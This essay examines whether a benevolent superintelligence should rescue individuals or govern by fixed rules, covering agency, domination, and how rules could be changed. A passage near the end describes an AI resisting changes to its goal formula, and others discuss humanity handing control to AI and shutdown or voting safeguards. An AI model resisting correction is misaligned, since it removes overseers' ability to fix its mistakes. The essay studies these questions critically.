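Van Inwagen offers this as a "defense", which *The Problem of Evil* (2005) explains is a story that may well be true for all anyone knows. He compares it to telling a disapproving aunt that a mother who left her children alone at night may have gone to get medical help. A defense is enough for a believer who only wants to show that suffering doesn't disprove God, but somebody who wants a superintelligence to let climbers die for the sake of regularity needs better evidence.

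The defense also permits a surprising amount of help. Rowe objects that ending the fawn's suffering early would not make the world massively irregular, though he grants that constant or very frequent interventions would. Van Inwagen says that humans have been so few, compared with other sentient creatures, that miraculously preventing all their suffering might not make a world massively irregular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the number of people helped at between 40 and 120 billion, and objects that he has fitted the idea of irregularity to the needs of his argument. If van Inwagen is right, a superintelligence could save every climber who falls without making the world massively irregular.

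The encyclopedia also gives a reason to doubt that irregularity is bad in itself. If a creator made other universes with nothing alive in them and interfered in them constantly, it is hard to see what would be wrong with that. Van Inwagen could reply that such a universe might be defective, as a clumsy poem is, even if nobody did wrong in making it. But if irregularity does no harm in an empty universe, its harm in ours probably comes from its effect on people's plans, which the arguments from planning and learning already cover.

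A superintelligence would not need miracles to help people. Like a mountain rescue team, it could catch a climber in a net without breaking any laws of nature. *On the natural law defense and the disvalue of ubiquitous miracles* (2016) argues, relatedly, that van Inwagen's account of miracles, which treats them as parallel to free human actions, makes it implausible that God would allow natural evils for the reasons van Inwagen gives.

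### Steering and seeming to steer

If the superintelligence hides its help well enough, a climber will feel just as she would have felt without it. In the comments under *Free to Optimize*, the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether Yudkowsky meant that a person could be in the same brain state in two situations and yet have more fun in one of them. If so, Ord doubted that Yudkowsky was talking about what most people call fun.

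Yudkowsky replied that he did mean this. By "fun" he meant what makes a life worth living, which can depend on facts outside the person's head. A man in love may feel the same whether the woman he loves is a real person or a puppet with no inner life, but Yudkowsky thought he was better off if she was real. He said a theory that counted only brain states would imply "simple wireheading", or producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain. He had made the same point in the essay about steering one's own life. Ord said this made more sense, but it sounded like a theory of the good life in which fun in the ordinary sense was not what mattered. He suggested using another word.

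Another reader thought most people would say their brain states completely determine how much fun they have, and proposed treating fun as only one part of a successful life. Yet another wrote that he cared about bad things happening even if he didn't know about them, and would not have the knowledge erased from his brain "and call it a success".

Yudkowsky seems right that people can care about more than their experiences. Parents want their children to be safe even after the parents are dead and can't feel anything about it. But that leaves open how much a person loses by being secretly rescued. The man in love with a puppet is wrong about nearly everything that matters in his relationship, while a woman who is secretly saved from one falling rock in thirty years of climbing is mistaken only about what happened that afternoon. She still found her own routes and tied her own knots, and the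 rescue kept her alive.

She might also want the secret help. If asked at the start, she might well have agreed to let the superintelligence save her life one day without telling her. Yudkowsky argued that a friendly AI should respect people's preference for really steering their own lives, and it would be odd for such an AI to ignore the opposite preference. His argument is therefore stronger against hidden help for people who don't want it than against all hidden help.

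### Are people fit to run the world?

Some people who discuss AI online doubt that human agency deserves this much protection. They argue that humans aren't fit to run the world and never will be, so a good future depends on restricting what they can do. A parent can eventually stop keeping a child away from broken glass, because we know from long experience that children grow up. But adults, they say, have talked about the need to become wiser for as long as there have been written records, and have made little progress. If societies behave better than they used to, it is because of material comfort and institutions, which work partly by restraining individuals. A superintelligence could do the institutions' job better, so on this view it should stay in charge.

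This may be too pessimistic about adults. People have seldom had strong incentives to become wise, and the scientific study of the mind is little more than a century old. Even if the pessimism is justified, it is mainly a reason to restrain people from hurting each other. It doesn't follow that anyone should correct a climber's choice of route. A background rule, such as one that makes explosives impossible, could also provide much of that restraint.

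A very capable guardian could safely restrain people less than governments do. A town council may ban fireworks because it can't undo burns. If burns healed overnight, it would have less reason for the ban.

A reader of *Free to Optimize* drew a comparison with the welfare state. He was about 99 per cent certain that he would prefer fixed rules for unemployment benefit to an official who decides what he deserves, or who considers whether paying him would encourage him to laze around the house. He presumably prefers rules partly because he distrusts officials, which wouldn't be a reason to distrust a superintelligence that was wise and kind. But he also seems to dislike having someone else manage his life, and he might object to that even from a superintelligence.

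### What the rules would cost

Someone can prefer fixed rules to individual help without accepting the present amount of suffering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the idea that natural laws excuse natural evils, because God could have chosen better laws. Intense pain could switch off when it served no purpose, and a specialised law could make very harmful viruses destroy themselves. A superintelligence that could bring about such background rules would prevent an enormous amount of harm without choosing whom to help. Refusing individual help would then allow only the harm that those rules didn't prevent.

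In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 1,000 would otherwise die each year, which is about the rate in rich countries today. Better rules would prevent 950 of these deaths, and individual help would prevent the other 50. If the superintelligence only follows rules, each resident faces, on average, a 0.05% risk each year of a death it could have prevented.

Economists price such risks using the value of a statistical life, which they calculate from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, an annual risk of death of 0.0005 comes to $5,000 per resident. The rules are worth keeping only if living without an individual rescuer is worth at least $5,000 a year to the average resident. Whether people care that much is partly an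 empirical question, and experimenters have measured what people will pay to keep control in much smaller decisions.

Less effective rules would make the cost much higher. Suppose they leave 200 deaths a year that individual help could prevent, a yearly risk of 0.002 per resident. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $13.2 million for 2023, so the cost would be $26,400 per resident. Most of the increase comes from the extra deaths, so the case for rules depends heavily on how much good rules can do.

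Both figures may be far too low, because people set these values when they expect to live about 80 years. If the town has only 50 deaths a year, and the risk is the same at every age, the average resident can expect to live another 2,000 years, so the town loses 100,000 years of life annually. With 200 deaths a year, the average resident can expect another 500 years, and the town again loses 100,000. Better rules leave fewer deaths, but each one takes more years of life, so the total loss doesn't shrink if distant years count as much as near ones. People may value their thousandth year less than their next one, but we can't assume that the remaining deaths matter little just because there are few of them.

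The sum also counts only deaths. A superintelligence that helped individuals could comfort the lonely and warn people against disastrous marriages, and it is hard to think of a background rule that would do either. It could give a scientist a hint that brought a discovery forward by thirty years, helping everyone who would have suffered in the meantime. For some people, losing these benefits might be worse than facing a slightly higher risk of death.

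Finally, the $5,000 loss is an average, and no resident actually loses that amount. In a given year, 50 of the 100,000 residents die. Some of them may be small children, who had no plans for the rules to protect. The residents might still reasonably prefer the rules if they had to choose before knowing who would die, much as people accept roads although they know that some drivers will be killed. But people don't know in advance which drivers will die, while a superintelligence might. The value of a statistical life doesn't apply to someone who is certain to die, since hardly anyone would accept $10 million in exchange for certain death.

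## The view that agency survives either way

Residents who give up so much for the sake of rules must believe that individual help would damage something the rules protect. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about decision theory and AI on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to doubt this. He argues that people's decisions can remain their own even if a superintelligence knows them in advance or carries them out on people's behalf.

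### Physics and a superintelligence

Nesov starts from an old puzzle about free will. If the laws of physics fix everything that happens, including every event in a climber's brain, it is hard to see how she decides anything. Philosophers called compatibilists answer that she decides as long as her action comes from her own deliberation. Her deliberation is itself a physical process, so physics can fix her action and she can still be the one who decides it.

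Nesov (2024), in *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, extends this answer to a superintelligence. Suppose it simulates the climber on Monday and learns that she will turn back on Friday. She will still turn back because she judges the snow unsafe, and the simulation is accurate only because it reproduces that judgement. Nesov compares this to a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions for a machine. Even if the compiler rearranges the code thoroughly and somebody then deletes the original, what the machine does still depends on what the programmer wrote. A superintelligence could similarly become better than the climber at predicting her decisions without making them for her.

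It might even show her a formal proof that she will turn back. But she can still carry on to the summit, which would make the proof wrong. If she would defy any such proof, nobody can show her a correct one. Only someone who always obeyed these proofs would act because of them, and Nesov remarks that "that's no way to live".

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Nesov adds that a superintelligence could make non-coercion one of its aims. People would keep some autonomy because they already existed, whether or not it could have created something better. He also warns that it could help too much, by solving so many problems that people have no meaningful challenges left.

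In his view, changing the person into something else, by force or by subtle manipulation, does destroy agency. The climber then no longer exists to make her own decisions, much as if an avalanche had killed her.

### Many possible lives

People change under ordinary influences too, so Nesov needs a way to distinguish a climber who has changed her own mind from one whose mind somebody else has changed. In *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* (2025), he proposes starting with all the lives she could possibly lead. In some she moves to the coast, and in others she meets a persuasive guide. Events partly determine how each life goes, but the whole collection depends only on her, because it contains what she would do in every possible set of circumstances.

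The next step is to discard the lives in which something rewrites her brain or a brilliant swindler deceives her. Some of the remaining lives contain no superintelligence. In others, her thinking improves a little, in harmless, unintrusive ways. Together, her decisions in these remaining lives show what she would legitimately decide.

Suppose a climber would give up climbing in nearly all the lives she might lead. A superintelligence can then fairly treat giving up as her own decision. But if she would give up only in the few lives where she hears one particular speech, a superintelligence that made sure she heard it would be imposing its own preference. A superintelligence also can't spare her the work of deciding, because in many of these lives there isn't one to ask and she has to think the question through herself.

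It is hard to choose which lives to discard and how to combine the rest. Nesov wants to leave most of this to the person's decisions within those lives. This is circular, because one must know which lives are free of tampering before trusting what she says in them. He hopes for a "fixpoint", which here would be a collection of lives in which she would approve of that same collection. There may be several of these. For example, she might approve of a collection full of cults if she joins a cult in some of her possible lives, but might not if she never joins one.

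### Control through circumstances

Several readers of the 2024 post thought Nesov had missed the main danger. One pointed out that a person who puts a kettle on a lit stove controls whether the water boils without directing the individual processes inside the kettle. Another said a superintelligence could arrange his circumstances so that he always decides as it wants. The immediate cause of his actions would still be inside him, but the superintelligence would be their ultimate cause.

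This is a serious weakness in the comparison with physics. Unlike physics, a superintelligence might choose a climber's circumstances based on what it foresees she will do in them, which would make its foresight a means of control.

Nesov replied that a person's response to one contrived situation does not show her behaviour as a whole, and that if the manipulation is strong enough, she is no longer present. He conceded that this is "not very useful" for keeping her present, but thought it helped to say what people should want from a superintelligence.

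His reply works better for extreme manipulation than for gentle arrangements. One reader imagined a superintelligence that tries to help him find a wife by hacking a driverless car to bump into his when he and a suitable woman are both looking for someone new. He said he would count this as help, like a friend seating two people together at dinner. He is plainly still present, and if he would marry her in most of the lives in which they meet, the decision is his. But in most of his possible lives they never meet. We can use Nesov's test to judge whose decision it was, but not who should choose which decisions people face. A superintelligence that arranged hundreds of such meetings could lead him into almost any life that he would accept one step at a time.

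A reader of the 2025 post worried that people who defer to an AI will fail to develop their own skills, perhaps including control over short-term urges. Nesov answered that he was disputing a different claim, that humans naturally become unnecessary in a world run by a superintelligence. He added that people's legitimate decisions would be enough to make them better able to act on their considered wishes.

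That leaves most of the objection unanswered. A climber who has let an AI plan her routes for twenty years can't read a mountain in her actual life, even if she can in other possible lives. Nesov may be less troubled by this than most because he accepts that humanity might one day exist only in a superintelligence's imagination. He suspected this idea was "too unapologetically transhumanist" for most of his readers.

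Nesov's argument is also mainly about decisions, whereas Yudkowsky was worried about the links between decisions and their results. If a superintelligence always catches a climber, she still makes all her own decisions, but climbing badly no longer leads to a fall. Even if Nesov is entirely right about foresight, people may have good reason to object to losing that link.

### Ana and Ben

The power to choose people's circumstances is also a problem for the rules proposal. Suppose the superintelligence will give the mountain town one of two new background rules: broken bones will heal in a day, or everyone will breathe easily in thin air. Ana climbs boldly by short, steep routes and often breaks bones. Ben takes long, careful routes, but the altitude stops him. With fast healing, Ana will become a famous climber and Ben will give up. With easy breathing, Ben will lead expeditions and Ana will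 retire at 25 after a bad fracture. The two rules are equally good for the town as a whole.

A superintelligence that foresees all this knowingly determines which of the two succeeds, whichever rule it introduces. It may choose fast healing for reasons unrelated to Ana, but it would have made the same choice if it had wanted to make her famous. If such foresight takes away people's agency, fixed rules don't preserve it. If it doesn't, because Ana still has to train and climb, then foresight isn't an objection to individual help either, and the superintelligence might as well give Ben better lungs.

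One solution is for the superintelligence to choose rules by their general features, without forecasting what will happen to particular people. It can do this because large groups are more predictable than their members. If each of 100,000 residents independently has a 30 per cent chance of breaking a bone in the next ten years, the total will almost certainly be between 29,500 and 30,500. The superintelligence can predict this without knowing which residents will break a bone. Yudkowsky relied on the same fact in 2004. He imagined an AI that is 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree with some proposition, but he doubted that any AI could predict that a particular person would walk into a barbershop in Spokane five years later.

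The superintelligence would still know that fast healing helps bold climbers more than careful ones. But fast healing would only change people's chances, like a government road that helps drivers more than cyclists. The drawback is that the superintelligence would have to ignore information that a kind person would normally want. If easy breathing would kill twelve people through a rare reaction, the superintelligence could learn the number but not who they were, so it could not warn them.

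Another way out is to satisfice, which means accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want this from an AI acting on their extrapolated wishes. It would give civilization "emergency first aid" without doing humanity's work or deciding its future. But both rules in the town are good enough, so the superintelligence still has to choose between them. Yudkowsky saw a similar problem for the programmers. He would call it gerrymandering if they searched the acceptable designs for one that suited them especially well. He would allow them about three tries, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question.

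Yudkowsky's way of counting measures how much a superintelligence could steer people by choosing rules. If 1,024 different sets of rules would be good enough, choosing freely among them gives it ten bits of influence, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. At most, it could pick ten residents and decide which of them succeed. It would foresee what happened to the other 99,990, but it could not also choose their outcomes. With individual help, it could make a separate choice for every resident. So although foresight makes the superintelligence responsible for what its rules do to Ana and Ben, having few sets of rules to choose from leaves it little room to design everybody's life.

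This limit depends on the rules being simple. If the superintelligence could set the healing time at 24.00137 hours instead of 24.00138, it would have far more sets of rules to choose from. Small differences can grow into large ones, so with good enough foresight it could use the last few decimals to make the kind of secret adjustments that Hume recommended. Cryptographers have a similar worry about the constants in their ciphers, so they sometimes take these constants from the digits of pi to show that nobody chose them for a hidden purpose. A superintelligence could use round numbers for the same reason.

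The superintelligence could also choose between Ana's rule and Ben's by chance. Yudkowsky proposed, half-jokingly, to roll thirteen dice for the random numbers his AI would need, in case they affected who ended up ruling Australia. He also wrote that the decision "to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". Choosing to roll dice is also a decision. But if the superintelligence can't predict the dice, it has decided only that Ana and Ben should have equal chances, and Ben can't complain that it preferred her.

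A defender of rules could also accept that the superintelligence foresees and chooses everything, but reply that only what happens after it sets the rules matters. Once bones heal in a day, Ana's success depends on whether she trains, because the superintelligence won't compensate if she stays in bed. A superintelligence that helped case by case might, and then her training would make no difference.

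This is a good reply as long as the superintelligence doesn't fit the rules to what it expects people to do. Suppose it wants Ana to succeed, and she could become either a bold climber or a careful one. It chooses fast healing if it foresees that she will be bold, and easy breathing if it foresees that she will be careful. She then succeeds whichever style she adopts. Her success still seems to depend on her if we consider only the rule that was chosen, because under that rule she would have failed if she had climbed in the other style. To judge whether it does depend on her, we have to consider the superintelligence's whole policy, including the rule it would have chosen for a different Ana. Ben, who is always careful, succeeds only if Ana turns out to be careful too.

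The same reply permits some individual help. The superintelligence could give Ben better lungs at birth and never interfere again. His success would then depend on his own efforts as much as Ana's depends on hers. Anyone who objects to the gift needs some other reason, such as the jealousy and pleading that personal gifts invite.

Of the three replies, the first is the most complete, because a superintelligence that hasn't forecast Ana's life can't fit a rule to it. The other two work well only if the possible rules are few and simple and the superintelligence changes nothing else about the world. If it could also rearrange everyone's starting position, it could produce almost any set of lives it wanted through simple rules without exceptions.

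### Malebranche's God

The French priest and philosopher Nicolas Malebranche (1638–1715) faced the same problem about God, and his God did choose the starting position. Malebranche believed that God is the only real cause. When one ball strikes another, the collision is only the occasion on which God moves the second ball. The laws of nature therefore hold only because God keeps to them, much as bones in the town heal quickly only because the superintelligence keeps them healing.

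Adams (2013), in *Malebranche's Causal Concepts*, explains the two ways Malebranche's God can act. God acts by a general volition when he acts because of a general law he has established. For example, when a thorn pricks Malebranche, God makes him feel pain because a law connects such injuries with pain. God acts by a particular volition when no general law determines what he does, as he would if he made Malebranche feel the same pain without an injury. Malebranche thought that God had used particular volitions to set up the world in all its detail and had hardly ever used them since, except in miracles.

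According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolas Malebranche* (2002), Malebranche admitted that God could have used particular volitions to prevent natural evils such as malformed offspring. This would have made the world more perfect, but God would have had to give up the simple and uniform way of acting that best shows his wisdom. Malebranche gave the same reason for why rain falls uselessly on the sea while sown fields need it.

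Malebranche called acting by particular volitions "base and servile". He thought limited minds decide case by case because they can't foresee every case, whereas an infinite mind can allow for all of them in advance. Plato had taken the opposite view, that rules are a substitute for intelligence. Malebranche's argument is a good reason to think that a very capable mind could govern by rules, but a poor reason for that mind to keep a rule it can see will do harm.

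According to Adams, Malebranche held that God knows all the consequences of all possible general laws and compares them before acting. God therefore knew about every thorn and every malformed child when he chose the laws. Malebranche answered that God permits these harms without willing them in particular. Adams compares this to the distinction between intending a result and knowingly causing it as a side effect. A doctor may give a dying patient strong painkillers to relieve her pain, foreseeing but not intending that they will shorten her life. Philosophers disagree about how much this distinction matters, and Adams suggests that applying it to God may be no more controversial than applying it to people.

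*Malebranche's Theodicy* (Rutherford, 2000) describes the same answer applied to salvation. God's laws distribute grace so that some people are saved and others are not, but this isn't preferential treatment because God doesn't act with the intention of saving those particular people. A superintelligence could similarly tell Ben that it chose fast healing because it was a good rule, not because it preferred Ana.

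Malebranche's God can say this more easily than a superintelligence can. He creates the world for his own glory, so the good and bad fortune of individuals is a side effect. A benevolent superintelligence changes the rules for people's sake, and Ana's success is one of the benefits that count in favour of fast healing. It can still say that it gave Ben's success equal weight, but not that what happened to Ana and Ben was beside the point. Malebranche also conceded that it would be unjust for God to let the laws of nature make innocent people suffer. He escaped this conclusion by saying that Adam's sin leaves nobody innocent, an explanation that a superintelligence could hardly offer Ben.

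The theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that Malebranche's God seemed to care only about the general features of the world, whereas providence requires God to intend every detail. Malebranche replied partly by distinguishing wanting something from acting to bring it about. God may want Malebranche in particular to make a certain charitable donation but not make him do it, because that would mean departing from God's own general laws. Similarly, a superintelligence that governs by rules could know Ben well and hope he succeeds, while doing nothing for him that it doesn't do for everyone.

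Scholars still disagree about what Malebranche's God wills when he acts by a general volition. On one reading, he wills a law, for example that all colliding balls rebound, and each rebound follows without a further volition. On the other, he wills each rebound separately, and these volitions count as general because they follow a law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nadler, Pessin and Stencil favour separate volitions, while Black, Jolley and Schmaltz deny that God has a volition for each particular effect.

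Adams finds some support for both readings but thinks Malebranche's fuller account favours the first. Malebranche wrote that God should not use two volitions where one is enough, and called the laws themselves "efficacious", meaning they can produce effects. *Occasionalism, Laws and General Will* also argues against separate volitions, partly because they would hide the real difference between Malebranche and Arnauld. Baker (2004), in *Malebranche On Laws Of Nature And God's General Volitions*, concludes that Malebranche's account is ambiguous and no single reading fits everything he wrote.

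A superintelligence could maintain fast healing in two ways. It could change human bodies once, so that bones mend without any further decision, or it could mend each broken bone itself, always following the same rule. If it never made an exception, climbers could plan equally well in both cases. But in the second case it would decide again at every fall, facing a particular injured person who would have some reason to plead for more than the rule allows. It also could not vanish when people no longer needed it, as Yudkowsky hoped it would, because the healing would stop.

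## Who sets the rules and who can change them

Even if the superintelligence never stopped the healing or made an exception, people in the mountain town would still be living under rules that something else had chosen. A commenter on *Free to Optimize* disliked this and asked for "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme the FAI [friendly AI] dreams up."

It isn't obvious what this reader would lose. Nobody chose how gravity works or how long bones take to heal, and few people feel oppressed by either. Even if all of humanity chose the new rules together, the reader would have one vote among billions. The complaint makes more sense if it is about having a superior, since the superintelligence that decided bones should heal fast could change its mind.

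### Kind masters

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 1997 that depending on such a power makes people unfree, even if it never interferes with them. On his view, people are free only if nobody could interfere with them at will, whereas a common view requires only that nobody does. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases all his life, but only through the master's goodwill. Pettit calls this dependence domination. He later gave the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband dotes on her and lets her do almost anything except eat macaroons. On Pettit's view, she would be unfree even if her husband forbade nothing, because law and custom would have let him forbid much more.

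Interference isn't always domination. Suppose I give you the key to my drinks cupboard and tell you to return it only at a day's notice. If I demand it tonight and you refuse, you are interfering with me, but on my own instructions. Pettit thinks a state can similarly tax and punish its citizens without dominating them if they share control over how it does so. Natural obstacles don't dominate people either. A climber who can't work for two months because of a broken leg has fewer options, but the injury doesn't put her under anyone's power.

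A superintelligence that keeps to its rules only by choice could stop. Because it is benevolent, it wouldn't do so on a whim, but it would have a reason to if it no longer thought the rules were good for people. A climber who plans her life around fast healing relies on the superintelligence not changing its mind. On Pettit's account, the superintelligence dominates her whether it governs by rules or helps case by case. It would dominate her even if it did nothing, since leaving people to age would then be its decision. The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied Pettit's account to friendly superintelligence in 2023 and concluded that kindness isn't enough, because people would still be in the position of pets with a kind owner.

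Fixed rules would at least spare people some of the usual effects of domination. Pettit observes that dominated people flatter the powerful and watch what they say, but people would have little reason to flatter a power that never adjusts anything to individuals.

Pettit's critics doubt that an unused power takes away any freedom. Matthew Kramer imagines a gentle giant who is strong and clever enough to rule his neighbours but hates the idea and keeps to himself. Kramer thinks they are about as free as they would be without him, because he is so unlikely to interfere. Pettit objects that if only the likelihood of interference mattered, slaves could free themselves by charming their masters. This is a good reply about human masters, but a weaker one about a superintelligence that can't be charmed. If it is as reliable as the giant, people who care only about what happens to them lose very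 little. People who mind being at anyone's mercy lose more, and there seem to be many of them.

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, makes a similar complaint without Pettit's vocabulary. She reports that many people working on AI in San Francisco hope for a "handover", in which humanity cedes control of its future to a godlike AI. People would then be "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation that they no longer steered. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would want such an AI to "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity" once people were satisfied that it shared their values. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have consented to it.

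A vote at the outset would address the lack of consent but would not prevent domination, just as someone who freely sells herself to a kind master is a slave from then on. To escape domination, people would need either continuing control over the superintelligence or some assurance that it could no longer interfere.

### Rules that nobody can change

A superintelligence could try to provide that assurance by giving up the power to break its rules. A promise wouldn't be enough, because it could break it. It would have to rebuild itself so that it could only maintain the rules, or change human bodies once and then destroy whatever it would need to change them again. People would also need to be able to check that it had done this, which might be difficult if it was much cleverer than they were.

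The rules would then be as stable as gravity, and the climber could plan her whole life around them. But any mistake would be permanent. If each of 100 rules had an independent 1 per cent chance of being seriously wrong, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one serious mistake. With ten rules the chance would be about 10 per cent, which is another reason to have few rules.

A superintelligence could know everything about human anatomy and still be wrong about what people will come to value, especially if they haven't decided yet. Yudkowsky asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to America in 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists, who might have been glad that slavery was gone, would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If a superintelligence had permanently fixed the rules in 1800 to suit the people then alive, their descendants would have had good reason to resent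 it. He suggests that later generations may also be horrified by things we consider harmless, such as sending children to school or keeping chimpanzees in cages.

An AI might make its rules permanent even if nobody intended it to. Suppose it always takes the action that scores highest on a fixed formula. If somebody proposes to change the formula, the AI will expect its altered self to take actions that score worse on the current one, so it will resist. Yudkowsky says this was one of the first problems he noticed when he asked what would happen if the programmers didn't get it right on the first try. The AI would resist whether the change would corrupt a good rule or fix a bad one.

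Yudkowsky warns that features like his proposed rules are often harder to remove from an AI's design than to add. This suggests leaving out anything doubtful at the start, since people can add it later. But leaving things out has drawbacks too. If the superintelligence waited 20 years to be sure that people would want slower ageing, a great many would die in the meantime.

### Rules that people can vote to change

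If people could amend the rules, they could correct mistakes, but they would find it harder to plan. Suppose the healing rule has a 1 per cent chance of changing each year. It then has a 74 per cent chance of lasting through a climber's 30-year career, but a bad rule would last 100 years on average. If the chance of change is 10 per cent a year, a bad rule would last only ten years on average, but the chance that the rule lasts through the climber's career falls to 4 per cent.

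People could do better than this by mostly changing bad rules and leaving good ones alone. They could also delay each change. With 30 years' notice, hardly anyone's career would be ruined, but people would have to put up with a harmful rule in the meantime. And some changes upset few plans. If bones began to heal in an hour instead of a day, few climbers would complain. But if healing went back to taking two months, a climber who had chosen dangerous routes because she expected to heal in a day would be in serious trouble.

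One proposal on an online forum would make AI systems and their rules easy to change. Its author wants superintelligence to be a "static place", not an agent. It would be something like a vast frozen map of possible worlds, which people could explore and reshape but which would have no goals of its own. For AI systems that do act in the physical world, he proposes giving every citizen a "change" button. If enough voters pressed it, perhaps half, people would switch the system off, reprogram it or redesign it completely. Citizens could also vote at any time on each sentence of a global constitution. Once a year, they would check that they could still turn the AI off and manage without it.

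The idea has some appeal as an answer to Pettit, because a place with no will can't dominate anyone. But something has to draw the map and work out what happens when people choose a new world, and it could steer them by what it puts on the map. The author's claim that static things are provably safe doesn't cover that risk. The annual test seems more useful, because a right to switch off the AI is worth little to people who would starve without it.

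Letting a simple majority change the rules would also make them unstable. If 49,000 of the mountain town's 100,000 residents wanted fast healing, 49,000 opposed it and 2,000 kept changing their minds, those 2,000 could reverse the rule repeatedly. Requiring two-thirds to change a rule would prevent this, but then a rule that 60 per cent of residents hated would stay in force.

A reader of *Free to Optimize* suspected that rules accumulate anyway, because people find them much easier to add than to repeal. By the time a rule looks bad, people have worked to get used to it, and those in charge would have to admit that their side was wrong to repeal it. This is probably partly true, but people do sometimes repeal even well-protected rules. The United States adopted a constitutional ban on alcohol in 1919 and repealed it in 1933, although each step needed the approval of three-quarters of the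 states. However, the ban's damage was easy to see, and many voters remembered life before it. By contrast, after several centuries of fast healing, nobody would remember what climbing was like without it.

Voting would give people control in Pettit's sense only if the superintelligence had to obey the result. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states and economies have served people's interests because they needed people to take part. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work can't ignore them for long. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, votes may matter less and less, and Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be effectively irreversible. They are describing ordinary institutions under competitive pressure, where nobody has to be benevolent. A benevolent superintelligence might count every vote faithfully, but it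 wouldn't need anything from the voters. It would be honouring the result out of goodwill, as Nora's husband might let her decide about macaroons.

Voters can also dominate each other. If bold climbers are always in the majority, careful climbers will always live under rules that suit the bold. People could avoid this by each living in a separate world with its own rules, and Yudkowsky considered basing the AI on individual wishes in roughly this way. He thought this might be a good final arrangement but a bad starting point, because people who decide together can still choose to split up later. Once everyone has a separate domain, nobody has the authority to redesign how the domains interact, so any mistake in the original division would be "enshrined forever". He also worried that infants might never grow into adult humans if an AI gave them only what they themselves wanted.

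### Rules that follow people's considered wishes

Under coherent extrapolated volition, the superintelligence would change the rules when people objected or when it foresaw that they would. As Yudkowsky put it, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". Suppose it foresaw that in 40 years climbers would bitterly regret the rule allowing fast healing, because it had made them careless of one another's safety. It could change the rule before anyone had cause for regret. If this worked, it would correct mistakes sooner than a vote could.

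The effect on planning is harder to judge. People's considered wishes probably change less than their votes, so the rules might be steadier. But the climber can't look up what humanity would want after years of education and argument. If the healing rule changed, she might get no warning and might not understand why. Yudkowsky's proposal reduces this problem by making the AI quicker to prevent things than to bring them about. If people's wiser selves would value something that people today can't comprehend, the AI should hesitate to push people towards it but might well stop them from destroying it.

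Yudkowsky originally wanted the AI to need broad agreement for anything large, then noticed that this requirement could lock in a mistake. Suppose any change needs the support of 95 per cent of people, and 94 per cent decide that this threshold is too high. They can't lower it, because that change would also need 95 per cent support. He therefore wanted compromise about rules but not about "meta-rules", the rules for changing rules, so that a strong enough majority could replace the whole procedure at once. This would make good procedures as well as bad ones easier to replace.

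As a further safeguard, Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would review the predicted outcome and approve or reject it before anyone irrevocably started the AI. The judge might catch a disaster. But a judge from 1800 might have rejected the world of 2000, and Yudkowsky doubted that people in the past should have a veto over the future.

Yudkowsky counted it as an advantage of CEV that humanity would never hand its destiny to "an external god, even a humane external god". Pettit's example of the drinks cupboard helps test this claim. If you keep the key because I told you to, I am in control. But if you keep it because a wiser me would have told you to, you are relying on your own opinion of what I would have said, even though you may be doing me a favour. Nora's husband could use the same reasoning to defend his ban on macaroons.

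Yudkowsky accepted this point about human beings. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should take that as final, because people are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of running other people's lives. But Yudkowsky thought an AI needed different precautions. If Fred insists on a wish that will kill him, and the AI explains the danger and then grants it, Yudkowsky thought the AI has done something close to murder. A competent superintelligence would certainly guess better than a friend, but overruling Fred would still deny him the last word, which is part of why he objects when a friend does it.

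Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that acts on people's considered wishes, would eventually give people a share of the power to change the rules. Yudkowsky expected CEV to turn gradually into direct voting as people became wise enough for their decisions to match those wishes. The AI would also shut down if that was people's considered wish.

### A superintelligence that leaves

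In 2008 Yudkowsky hoped that the superintelligence would vanish once people no longer needed it. It couldn't dominate anyone if it no longer existed, but Pettit would presumably still object if it had only withdrawn and could come back, like Kramer's giant in retirement.

Some rules would remain after the superintelligence left. For example, if it had changed human bodies to heal fast and children inherited the change, people would continue to heal fast. If an inherited change turned out to be a mistake, people would have to repair it without help. That might be easy if they had learned enough by then, or impossible if they had relied on the superintelligence for everything. Before leaving, it could teach people how its rules worked and give them the tools to change those rules. They could then correct its mistakes, but they would have to agree on how to use the tools, which brings back the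 difficulties of voting.

People could also build another superintelligence, perhaps a much worse one. The first could prevent this by leaving behind a rule that made it impossible, but then people would live under that rule with nobody left who could change it.

Somebody must also decide when people are ready to do without the superintelligence. If the superintelligence decides, people remain subject to its judgement, and it may keep finding reasons to stay. If people decide, they may dismiss it too early. A date fixed in advance, such as 100 years after it arrives, would take the decision away from both. Most countries set the voting age this way, letting people vote at 18 without testing their maturity. Everybody could plan for a fixed date, though it might turn out to be too early or too late.

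A fixed date seems the most promising of these, provided that the superintelligence uses the time until then to prepare people to manage without it. They would live under its power for a century, but they would know when that power would end.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI at all. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems. She noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but also that there would be many cases in which people should stay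 in charge even if they made worse decisions.

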